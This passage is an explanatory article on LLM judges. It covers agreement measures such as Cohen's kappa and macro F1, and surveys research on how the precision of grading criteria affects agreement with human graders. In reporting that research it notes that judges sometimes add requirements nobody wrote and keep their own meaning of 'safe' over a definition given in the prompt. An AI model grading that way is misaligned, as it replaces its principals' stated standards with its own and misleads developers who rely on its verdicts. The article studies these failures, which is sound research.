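# How the precision of grading criteria affects whether LLM judges agree with people

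## What is an LLM judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that grades text against criteria a person wrote. The text is usually another model's output, such as a summary, a medical answer or a reply to a customer. Expert readers remain the standard for this work, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures cost less, but they mostly count the words an output shares with a reference answer, which is a poor way to tell whether a diagnosis makes sense.

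An LLM judge knows what the person who wrote the criteria wants only from its prompt. If that person writes "good quality" but means "short, and no apologies", the judge isn't told about apologies. So the wording of criteria should matter, and researchers have tried to measure how much. Their results are hard to understand without some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### What goes in and what comes out

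A typical prompt for a judge contains a description of the task, the text to grade, the criteria and a scale. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) also includes an optional reference answer among the inputs, and lists three possible outputs: a result (a score, label or ranking), an explanation of the result, and feedback on how to improve the text. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* has a representative template for grading summaries. It describes each score from 5 to 1, where 1 is for a summary that is "not grounded" (not supported by its source). It also tells the model to assess the summary on each criterion before scoring it, and has slots for the reference, the original prompt and the response.

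Companies use LLM judges to test products before release. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, moved from manual grading to LLM judges, with criteria from its product team and periodic checks against people's judgments. Benchmarks for medical chat and research replication also depend on LLM judges. Some developers use a judge's verdicts as the reward in training, so a misread criterion can affect what the model learns. Research on LLM judges in medicine has grown steeply, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7 eligible studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

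### Grading formats

An LLM judge can grade one text at a time, which is called direct assessment, or pick the better of two, which is called pairwise comparison. The two methods can give conflicting results. For example, a judge may give text A a 5 and text B a 4, then fail to prefer A when it compares them side by side.

Comparing two texts has advantages when quality is hard to put into words. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys graded model outputs on 30 legal tasks, with the outputs deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did (a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150), and the pattern held for LLM judges. But a comparison doesn't show whether either text is good enough, and often there is no second text to compare. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev,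 Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on grading essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests, uses direct assessment for roughly these reasons.

A criterion is one stated quality, such as "faithful to the source". A rubric is a set of criteria, usually with score descriptions, which explain what each score on the scale means. Holistic grading applies the whole rubric at once and returns one overall score, while analytic grading returns a separate score for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, favour analytic grading, partly because it keeps a good impression of one quality from affecting the score for another, and partly because it shows which criterion the judge gets wrong. Their software sends each criterion to the model in a separate request, and the model returns a yes or no, a point on an ordered scale, or an unordered category.

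### Six ways to write "concise"

The precision of a criterion is a matter of how few different readings its wording allows. Suppose someone runs a help desk and wants short replies from its chatbot. They could write:

1. The name of the quality: "Is the reply concise?"
2. A definition: "A concise reply uses no more words than a full answer needs."
3. Score descriptions: "3: nothing could go without losing part of the answer. 2: one or two sentences could go. 1: padding makes up half the reply or more."
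4. Graded examples: "'Great question! I'd be happy to help. Your refund will arrive on Friday.' This scores 1."
5. Separate parts: "Does the reply open with pleasantries? Does it repeat the customer's question? Does it hedge without need? Does it explain things nobody asked about?"
6. A version for the case: "The customer asks when a refund will arrive. Pass the reply if it gives the date and adds at most one further sentence."

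Commercial tools contain several of these. Arize's *Conciseness* evaluator defines the quality much as in step 2 and lists pleasantries, hedging and redundant restatement among the things to detect. Strands Agents' *Conciseness Evaluator* describes three scores, the middle one for a response that "could be shorter but isn't egregiously verbose". That score counts as a pass, so an author who wanted concise replies but never checked the threshold would let wordy ones through.

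Each rewrite resolves some ambiguities but leaves others. The definition in step 2 doesn't specify what counts as a full answer. The score descriptions in step 3 overlap. In the refund reply of step 4, two sentences could be cut, which earns a 2, but they also make up more than half the words, which earns a 1. The example settles which score applies, at least for similar replies. Step 5 doesn't count any kind of padding its author forgot to list.

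Step 6 is a case-specific criterion, written for a single prompt or a small group of prompts. It leaves the judge the least to interpret, but it takes the most work to write and can't be reused beyond those prompts. ResearcherBench, a benchmark of AI research questions that Rao and Callison-Burch use to test their software, has 931 criteria for 65 questions.

The list isn't a strict order, since an author can supply examples without a definition, or split a criterion into parts without describing any scores. It also doesn't rank the six by how well they work; experiments have to determine that.

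### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of texts to which judge and person give the same grade. It can flatter a judge badly when most texts get the same grade anyway. Take 100 texts. A person passes 80 of them, a judge also passes 80, and the two agree on 70:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 65 | 15 |
| Person fails | 15 | 5 |

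Seventy per cent sounds respectable. But two graders who each passed 80% of texts at random would both pass a given text with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance alone therefore gives 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In the example, κ = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06. The judge is close to worthless because, as the table shows, it failed only five of the 20 texts that the person failed. A program that passed every text would reach 80% agreement, higher than the judge's 70%, but its kappa would be exactly 0.

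Real judges show the same gap between percent agreement and kappa, though a smaller one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges. On JudgeBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the labels 66.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.309. The gap the paper emphasizes, 33 to 41 points on the MT-Bench benchmark, is larger, but part of it arises because the percentage leaves out items that people had called a tie.

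Kappa also misleads when nearly every text gets the same grade, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements can change kappa greatly. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two sets of ratings for one quality matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. A negative kappa formally means agreement worse than chance, which doesn't seem a useful description of these ratings, so it is sensible to report both kappa and the rate of exact agreement.

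Macro F1 is another measure suited to lopsided grades, because it counts the rare label as much as the common one. For each label, F1 is twice the number of texts that both graders gave that label, divided by the number of times the two graders used it in total. Macro F1 is the average over the labels. In the example, F1 is 0.81 for passes and 0.25 for fails, so macro F1 is 0.53. Medical benchmarks often use this measure, following HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria from physicians.

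For scores on a scale, researchers often report a correlation:

- Pearson's measures how closely the judge's scores and the person's fall on a straight line.
- Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of scores.
- Kendall's tau takes every pair of texts and compares how often judge and person put them in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders.

None of the three measures is affected by a constant offset. A judge that marks every text one point below the person has a perfect correlation but no exact agreement. Researchers sometimes want this. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, chose Kendall's tau because judges tend to score in a narrower range than people, or consistently higher or lower. An offset is harmless if the aim is to rank ten chatbots, but it matters if a score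 of 3 decides whether a reply goes out to a customer.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of graders and several kinds of scale, so it is commonly used to measure inter-judge agreement, meaning how closely several LLM judges match one another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports inter-judge agreement separately from agreement with people because judges can have one without the other. A judge can also be consistent with itself without agreeing with human labels. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but its kappa against the JudgeBench labels was 0.289.

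An agreement score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. Agreement on 70% of pass/fail verdicts may be no better than guessing, while a kappa of 0.7 is good. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure, compared one judge with 50 human raters and found a Pearson correlation of 0.84, a Spearman correlation of 0.75, and 70% agreement once the scores were sorted into pass, borderline and fail. Although the judge and the raters often reached similar verdicts, they hardly agreed on which of the listed faults had led to a low score (an F1 of 0.11).

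### Agreement with whom?

Most of these figures compare a judge with annotators, people whom researchers recruited to grade a set of texts. Annotators' grades may not match the intent of the person who wrote the criterion, which is the standard that person would apply if they graded every text themselves. For example, annotators for the help desk might accept "Great question!" in a concise reply, while the manager who wrote the criterion would not. A judge that agreed perfectly with those annotators would then accept replies that the manager would reject.

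Measured agreement can vary widely depending on whose grades the judge is compared with. The healthcare review by Li and colleagues describes one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. Few studies collect grades from the person who wrote the criteria, since that person would have to do the grading they wanted the judge to do.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, collected grades from the people who created the tasks, because they know what solution they had in mind. Three reviewers graded each of 45 exam solutions without knowing where it came from, and the task's creator graded it separately. The study then tested whether the judge came about as close to the creator's grade as each of five reviewers did. The judge met this standard against three of the five on solutions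 that people had written, alone or with AI help, but against none on solutions from language models. With so few solutions and reviewers, this is only weak evidence of how well the judge matches the creator's intent, but annotator labels can't provide such evidence.

### Why people's agreement with one another is the yardstick

A criterion such as "concise" has no answer key, so two careful people with the same rubric will grade some texts differently, and no judge can match them both every time. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians decided whether answers met each criterion and agreed on 75.6% of items, for a kappa of 0.512. On the other 24.4%, a judge can match only one of them, so its average agreement with the two physicians cannot exceed 75.6 + 24.4/2 = 87.8%.

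A judge's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two people agreed on 89.6% of criteria (κ = 0.75) and a single LLM verdict agreed with a person on 89.9% (κ = 0.74), so replacing one of the people with the model would barely change the level of agreement. A kappa of 0.5 would be poor on that task but ordinary between the Japanese physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the original HealthBench, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reaches a macro F1 of 0.709 as a judge. Physicians there disagree with each other in about 22.5% of cases, and the paper argues that this probably explains the modest score better than any weakness in the model.

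That ceiling applies to agreement with a group of graders. If the goal is to match one author's intent, the limit is how consistently that author would grade the same text twice, which may be much higher. Disagreement among people can still show that a criterion is unclear. Anthropic advises developers to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments. When two experts disagree about a text, either the criterion's wording is ambiguous or they want different things, and better wording can fix only the ambiguity.

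## Why does a vague criterion let a judge depart from what its author meant?

Suppose a manager wants to send her staff an end-of-year email. She has a language model draft 100 versions and tells an LLM judge to pass the ones that are "inclusive". Forty drafts name many holidays, 30 name one, and 30 name none. The manager thinks an inclusive email should mention everybody's holiday, so she would pass only the 40 that name many. The judge interprets "inclusive" as favouring nobody's holiday, so it passes only the 30 that name none.

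| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manager passes | 0 | 40 |
| Manager fails | 30 | 30 |

The judge and the manager agree only on the 30 drafts that name a single holiday, which both fail. Chance alone would give 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54% agreement, so κ = (0.30 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ −0.52. A coin toss would agree with the manager more often than the judge does, and reversing all of the judge's verdicts would do better still (κ ≈ 0.44). Yet the judge hasn't misread any of the emails, and both accept that the email should be inclusive.

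### How the judge settles on a reading

The word "inclusive" allows both readings. The manager meant one and may never have noticed the other. The judge received only the word and had to return a pass or a fail, so it used a reading from its training, and the verdict doesn't show that it chose between two readings.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to bodies, feelings or reputations. It is vague if its meaning is clear but its boundary isn't, as with "tall". "Inclusive" is both ambiguous and vague. Even after the manager explains that she wants many holidays, the judge still has to decide whether three is many. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that models settle on one meaning partly because training penalises hedging, and partly because the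 people who deploy them demand a single label. A judge that can only answer "pass" or "fail" has no way to indicate that the answer depends on what the manager meant.

The judge then applies its reading consistently to all 100 drafts, and a second run gives the same verdicts. Another judge with similar training may well share that reading, in which case the two will agree perfectly. A developer who checked only consistency between runs and agreement between judges would conclude that the judge was reliable.

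If the judge grades each text several times and the majority verdict is used, random mistakes partly cancel out, but an error that the judge makes every time remains. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that most of the benefit came within three to five gradings.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer that three bar examiners in Thailand scored 1, 7 and 8 because they disagreed on a point the regulations don't address. Three LLM judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. More capable models did not move towards the low-scoring examiner's reading, so upgrading the model wouldn't have helped if that examiner had written the criterion. Developers usually choose the judge closest to the panel's average, which would have screened out any judge that shared the minority view.

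Ambiguity can also make the human grades used to check a judge unreliable. If a rater thinks that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable but the form allows only one answer, the grade depends on how that rater chooses between them, and a judge may choose differently. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The standard validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings.

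A rubric can be ambiguous even when each criterion is clear, if its author hasn't settled what happens when the criteria conflict. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. One answer offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. Each meets two of the four criteria. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if options and cost are given more weight, and the second wins by the same margin if decisiveness and brevity are. On 400 such conflicts with no rule for resolving them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption behind its verdict 29.8% of the time.

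Judges differ in how they fill in what a vague criterion leaves unstated. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses on qualities such as clarity and detail. The judges often agreed about the separate qualities but still preferred different responses, because they weighted the qualities differently.

Stating the weights would remove that disagreement, but people can still interpret the criteria themselves differently. Pan and colleagues showed this without an LLM judge. They combined each person's scores on the criteria by a fixed rule and compared the result with that person's overall preference. The two conflicted in only 0.6% of cases. When they replaced the person's own scores with the average of other raters' scores, the conflict rate rose to 28.8%.

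### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Unlike the manager, who knows what she means, a group of raters can share a standard that none of them has put into words, and a judge can't learn it from the prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found signs of such standards in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared three LLM judges from their vendors' cheaper ranges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation.

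Every judge graded the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, without examples. The texts came from seven public datasets that people had already graded. On the two with pass/fail criteria, RiceChem (students' chemistry answers) and HealthBench, the judges matched the human verdict 70% to 81% of the time. The other five mostly use scales, and on those the judges agreed with one another more than with people. The figures below for Jev and the three LLM judges are quadratic-weighted kappas, which give a disagreement more weight the further apart the two scores are.

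| Dataset | What people graded | Judges with one another | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| FED (turns) | Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| FED (dialogues) | Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| HelpSteer2 | AI assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| LFQA | Long answers by ChatGPT or Reddit users | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| USR (Topical-Chat) | Replies in chats about given facts | 0.65 | 0.53 |
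| USR (PersonaChat) | Replies in casual chats | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The gap remained on all seven rows when the Decider replaced Jev. It also remained when the LLM judges reasoned for longer, and when Rao and Callison-Burch used more expensive models as judges.

The best clue to the cause comes from the essays, which trained raters had scored on six qualities, including cohesion and grammar. The score descriptions for cohesion mention things a reader can point to, such as transitional words. On cohesion, Jev and the LLM judges gave exactly the raters' score 36% to 45% of the time, close to the 45% at which the raters matched each other. The descriptions for grammar differ only in the quantity of errors: "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal", "few or no". On grammar, the judges matched the raters on between 0.4% and 19% of essays, while the raters matched each other on 50%. The judges' grammar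 scores averaged one to two levels below the raters'.

How many errors count as "some" depends on who is writing. The raters had learned to expect the English of learners in grades 8 to 12, but the judges had only the descriptions and a note that the top level meant "native-like facility". Much of the disagreement seems to be about how strictly to score. Adding one level to every score, across all six qualities, raised the judges' exact agreement to between 47% and 60%, around the raters' own 51%. Jev also ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did.

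The criterion for "engaging" replies, which was worded identically in the two USR datasets, supports the same conclusion. The judges scored 0.7 to 1.0 levels below the raters on PersonaChat, but at most 0.3 below on Topical-Chat. Raters had given the top level more often on PersonaChat (59% of ratings, against 35% on Topical-Chat), perhaps because they were comparing each reply with the others in the set. In HelpSteer2, the judges came closest to the human scores on verbosity, which a reader can see directly in the text. They did worse on correctness, where the human scores closely followed overall helpfulness (a correlation of 0.94).

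Sometimes the judges applied a criterion more literally than the raters did. One answer in LFQA claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of three raters called it "entirely accurate", while the judges chose "partially accurate" and the three LLM judges named the error. In another dataset, raters had to decide whether a reply made good use of a given fact. In 18 cases there was no fact to use, and the raters passed all 18, while Jev failed 16. These disagreements lower a judge's measured agreement with people, but an author who meant the criterion literally would agree with the judge.

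Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory, since they inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and never rewrote a criterion to see whether the errors went away. They leave several other explanations open:

- The judges may all read criteria too literally.
- They may have absorbed the same habits in training.
- They may be reluctant to award top scores.
- Where raters disagreed among themselves, that disagreement may account for some of the errors.

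Random noise in the human scores is a poor explanation for Jev's errors on the essays, because 99.5% of them were too low, and noise would cause errors in both directions. The Decider's result is harder to explain. It read the same descriptions, also without examples, and in one configuration it matched the essay scores 51.0% of the time, almost the raters' own agreement rate. Nothing in its disclosed training data accounts for this, so a judge can evidently come close to the raters' standard even when no one has written it down. Rao and Callison-Burch propose, as one test, giving the same descriptions to untrained people. If these people also scored the essays low, missing conventions would be the more likely cause of Jev's errors.

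### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the manager rewrites her criterion as "Pass the email if it names at least three holidays", and kappa is still poor. The new wording removes most of the old ambiguity, but the judge may be grading by some other standard of inclusiveness instead of the rule. Or it may be unable to apply the rule correctly, for instance because it doesn't recognise some of the holidays. The scores alone don't show which, and adding detail to a rule that is already clear is unlikely to fix either problem.

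When a criterion matches a judge's own standard, it is hard to tell whether the judge is applying the criterion, because the grades would be the same either way. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 judges whether users' requests were safe, and found that removing the definition of "safe" from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. They then changed the definition. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe; another counted even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%.

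When Alloula and colleagues kept the new definitions but called the two classes "1" and "2", with no mention of safety, the judges made more than twice as many of the changes they should have. Most judges could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so misunderstanding doesn't explain this failure. Rewording a criterion can therefore help, but by removing a word to which the judge attaches its own meaning rather than by adding precision. The manager might do well to leave "inclusive" out of her prompt. Safety is probably an extreme case, since developers train models hard to stick to a particular view of it.

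Other papers report milder versions of the problem. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that stating a criterion helped Qwen3 models predict preferences, but they were still less accurate when the criterion went against what most people prefer. The review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites research in which judges often applied their own interpretations of common criteria instead of following the prompt's instructions.

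The numbers on a scale can affect a judge's grades even when each number has a written description. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of score descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", then converted the scores back to the original scale. A judge that followed only the descriptions would give the same grades as before, apart from normal variation between runs. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time under the normal numbering but matched it only 80.8% of the time after the reversal. GPT-5.4's agreement with its own scores dropped much less, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, this agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations, and in 30 of them by more than the two-point threshold that Kim and colleagues had set.

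The most dramatic figures come from a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which is a small and old model. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. But the judge did little better when the criterion stayed the same and an answer written to satisfy it was replaced with one written to violate it. The verdict then changed in 37.7% of cases. The judge may therefore lack the skill to grade these answers, so the experiment is weak evidence that it ignored the criterion.

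Pan and colleagues gave judges the score on each criterion, so they didn't need that skill, and told them to declare no winner if each response was better on some criterion. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, got all the easy cases right but named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, where the rule forbade it. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same response in both presentation orders, it always chose the one that won on more criteria, although the rule expressly banned majority voting. With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

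This large improvement suggests that reasoning can prevent much of this failure to follow the rule when the rule is explicit and someone else has scored the criteria. Real responses are harder to judge. Given the same kind of rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases where four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. It may have been following the rule, because a judge that scores one criterion differently from the raters may find no conflict.

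In a study by Peng and colleagues, the strongest LLM judges applied clear criteria about as accurately as human graders. The researchers took yes/no criteria for research reports and for records of AI agents writing code, removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and had people label the rest. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a judge gets the "yes" cases and the "no" cases right. The best judge on research reports scored 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for people, and the best on coding records scored 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people.

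The judges' two main kinds of remaining error were treating partial evidence as fully satisfying a criterion and adding requirements that nobody had written. The errors also differed between models. Among three leading judges, the average overlap in errors was only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. An ambiguous criterion would be more likely to cause errors in several judges at once, so Peng and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the models rather than to the criteria.

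Changing the wording of the instructions had uneven effects on these errors. Telling judges to require that a criterion be explicitly and completely met raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking about one criterion at a time, without rewording it, helped more consistently. Every judge tested did worse on the coding records, which averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), when it had to check four or five criteria in one request, often by more than ten points.

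A judge whose scores agree poorly with people's may still have the skill to grade well. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined two judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. For fluency, both judges' scores agreed with experts less than chance, but simple classifiers given the activations agreed with the experts better than chance. The activations therefore contained some information about fluency that the scores didn't reflect.

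## How much does adding detail raise agreement with people?

If LLM judges make mistakes because criteria are too vague, more detailed criteria should bring their grades closer to people's. A Microsoft team tested this in 2024 and found a small effect. In 2025, researchers at the University of Tokyo and the electronics company NEC found a much larger one. The two experiments removed different things from the prompt and used different kinds of criteria, and both differences affect the results.

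### Most of the gain came from the name

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, collected eight datasets that people had already scored, on 34 qualities in all, from fluency to surprise. The texts include news summaries, chat replies, short stories and worked solutions to reasoning problems. Each judge graded them with three prompts, which gave it more and more information about the quality in question. For the "logicality" of a story, the prompts ran like this:

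- The generic prompt asked for the quality of the response, from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good).
- The criterion prompt added the word "Logicality" as the rubric, with no explanation.
- The full rubric defined logicality as how far the story obeys common sense and described all five scores. A story "full of absurd things" gets a 1.

The judges never saw a reference answer. Murugadoss and colleagues took the average of 20 scores for each text and computed its Pearson correlation with people's scores. These are the results for each judge, averaged over the criteria:

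| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Averaged over the six judges, naming the criterion raised agreement with people by 0.037, and adding the definition and score descriptions raised it by another 0.017. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gains were 0.054 and 0.001. Only the small models Llama 3 8B and Mistral gained more from the definition and score descriptions than from the name. For Phi-3, adding them erased about three quarters of the gain from the name.

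The rubric's effect also depended heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Texts | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheNextChapter | Stories | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| Hanna | Stories | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| Roscoe | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| TopicalChat | Conversations | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
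| Flask | Varied questions and problems | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| InstruSumm | Summaries that follow instructions | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| OpinSummEval | Summaries of reviews | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.328 |

Going from the criterion's name to the full rubric raised the correlation by between 0.043 and 0.067 on the stories and the reasoning problems. On the other five datasets, it changed the correlation by at most 0.014 and did not always raise it. Among the types of criteria, those about how engaging a text is, such as surprise and empathy, gained most from the full rubric.

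Murugadoss and colleagues published these results in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025, but every judge they tested dates from 2024 or earlier.

### What a score without a prompt can tell us

Murugadoss and colleagues also tried grading with no prompt at all. A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

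PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | task, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model assigned to token tᵢ given the task and all the tokens before it. If the model assigned every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A low perplexity means that the text was predictable to the model, usually because it resembles the model's training data. Murugadoss and colleagues report mostly positive correlations between perplexity and human scores but don't explain the sign. Presumably they counted low perplexity as high quality.

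Perplexity is calculated without reference to any grading criterion, yet it often agreed with people better than the judges did. Its correlation with human scores for fluency was 0.430, while the prompted judges' correlations were between 0.310 and 0.314 across all prompts. The gap was wider for readability (0.731 against 0.341 with the full rubric). The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because there are no perplexity figures for the two GPT models, but perplexity also did better within single models. Mistral's perplexity had a correlation of 0.324 with people's scores, against 0.311 for its grades with the full rubric. For Prometheus-2, a model that its developers fine-tuned for grading, the figures were 0.333 and 0.266.

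A judge can therefore agree with people about fluency without using the description of it in the prompt. People tend to like the sort of prose that models learn from, so a judge that rewarded familiar-looking text would agree with them fairly well. Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that judges partly do this, which would explain why extra instructions made so little difference.

The evidence for this is indirect. Perplexity and a judge's scores can both correlate with human scores without being closely related to each other, so a better test would compare each judge's scores with its own perplexity. Familiarity also can't be the full explanation. When the criterion was whether chat replies were grounded, perplexity barely correlated with human scores (0.108 at best), but Llama 3 70B reached about 0.30 with a prompt. The correlation of 1.000 between perplexity and human scores for harmlessness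 is best ignored, because real ratings hardly ever produce a perfect correlation unless there are only a few of them.

### A larger effect on BiGGen Bench

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, started with a detailed prompt and removed parts of it. They used BiGGen Bench, which covers nine kinds of task, including reasoning and tool use. Each question comes with its own criterion, score descriptions and a reference answer that deserves a 5. The judges were two 2024 models, GPT-4o (the August version) and Llama 3.1 70B. Each judge graded every response five times, and the table shows how the average of those scores correlated with people's scores.

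| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the reference answer and the criteria are both essential. That seems a bit strong for GPT-4o, whose agreement with people fell by only 0.028 when they removed the reference answer and kept the criteria. The two partly substitute for each other. Adding criteria raised GPT-4o's agreement by 0.075 when it had a reference answer and by 0.151 when it didn't. For Llama the difference was larger, 0.086 against 0.235. This makes sense, since a judge can infer much of what the author wanted by reading an answer the author considers perfect.

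Judges that saw descriptions only for scores 1 and 5 agreed with people at least as well as judges that saw descriptions for all five scores. On BiGGen Bench, removing the criteria had almost no effect on how consistently a judge repeated its own scores. For GPT-4o, Krippendorff's alpha across the five gradings was 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.909 without the criteria, although its correlation with people dropped when the criteria were removed.

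How far do these results contradict the Microsoft ones? Less than the two abstracts suggest, because Yamauchi and colleagues never tested a prompt that contained only the criterion's name. When they removed the criteria, they substituted a general-purpose prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Their experiment therefore measures the name and the description together. The nearest match in the earlier experiment is the step from the generic prompt to the full rubric, with no reference answer in either case:

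| Experiment | Judge | Gain from generic prompt to full criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Murugadoss and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.055 |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 0.068 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.151 |
| Yamauchi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.235 |

Even in this fairer comparison, the gain on BiGGen Bench was about three times as large. The datasets are more likely to explain most of this difference than the judges, which are similar in age and type.

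### Essays and exams

Essay grading tests this more cleanly, because examining boards write long rubrics and thousands of essays already have human scores. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models from 2024 grade 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test. The prompt contained the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or just an instruction to rate the response from 0 to 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B all agreed better with the human scores when given a rubric, but the long version improved quadratic-weighted kappa over the short one by less than 0.01, if at all. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less as the rubric got longer, because its scores kept rising.

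*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared a short prompt with the full rubric on three sets of essays. The judges were three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 2024, and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, from 2025.

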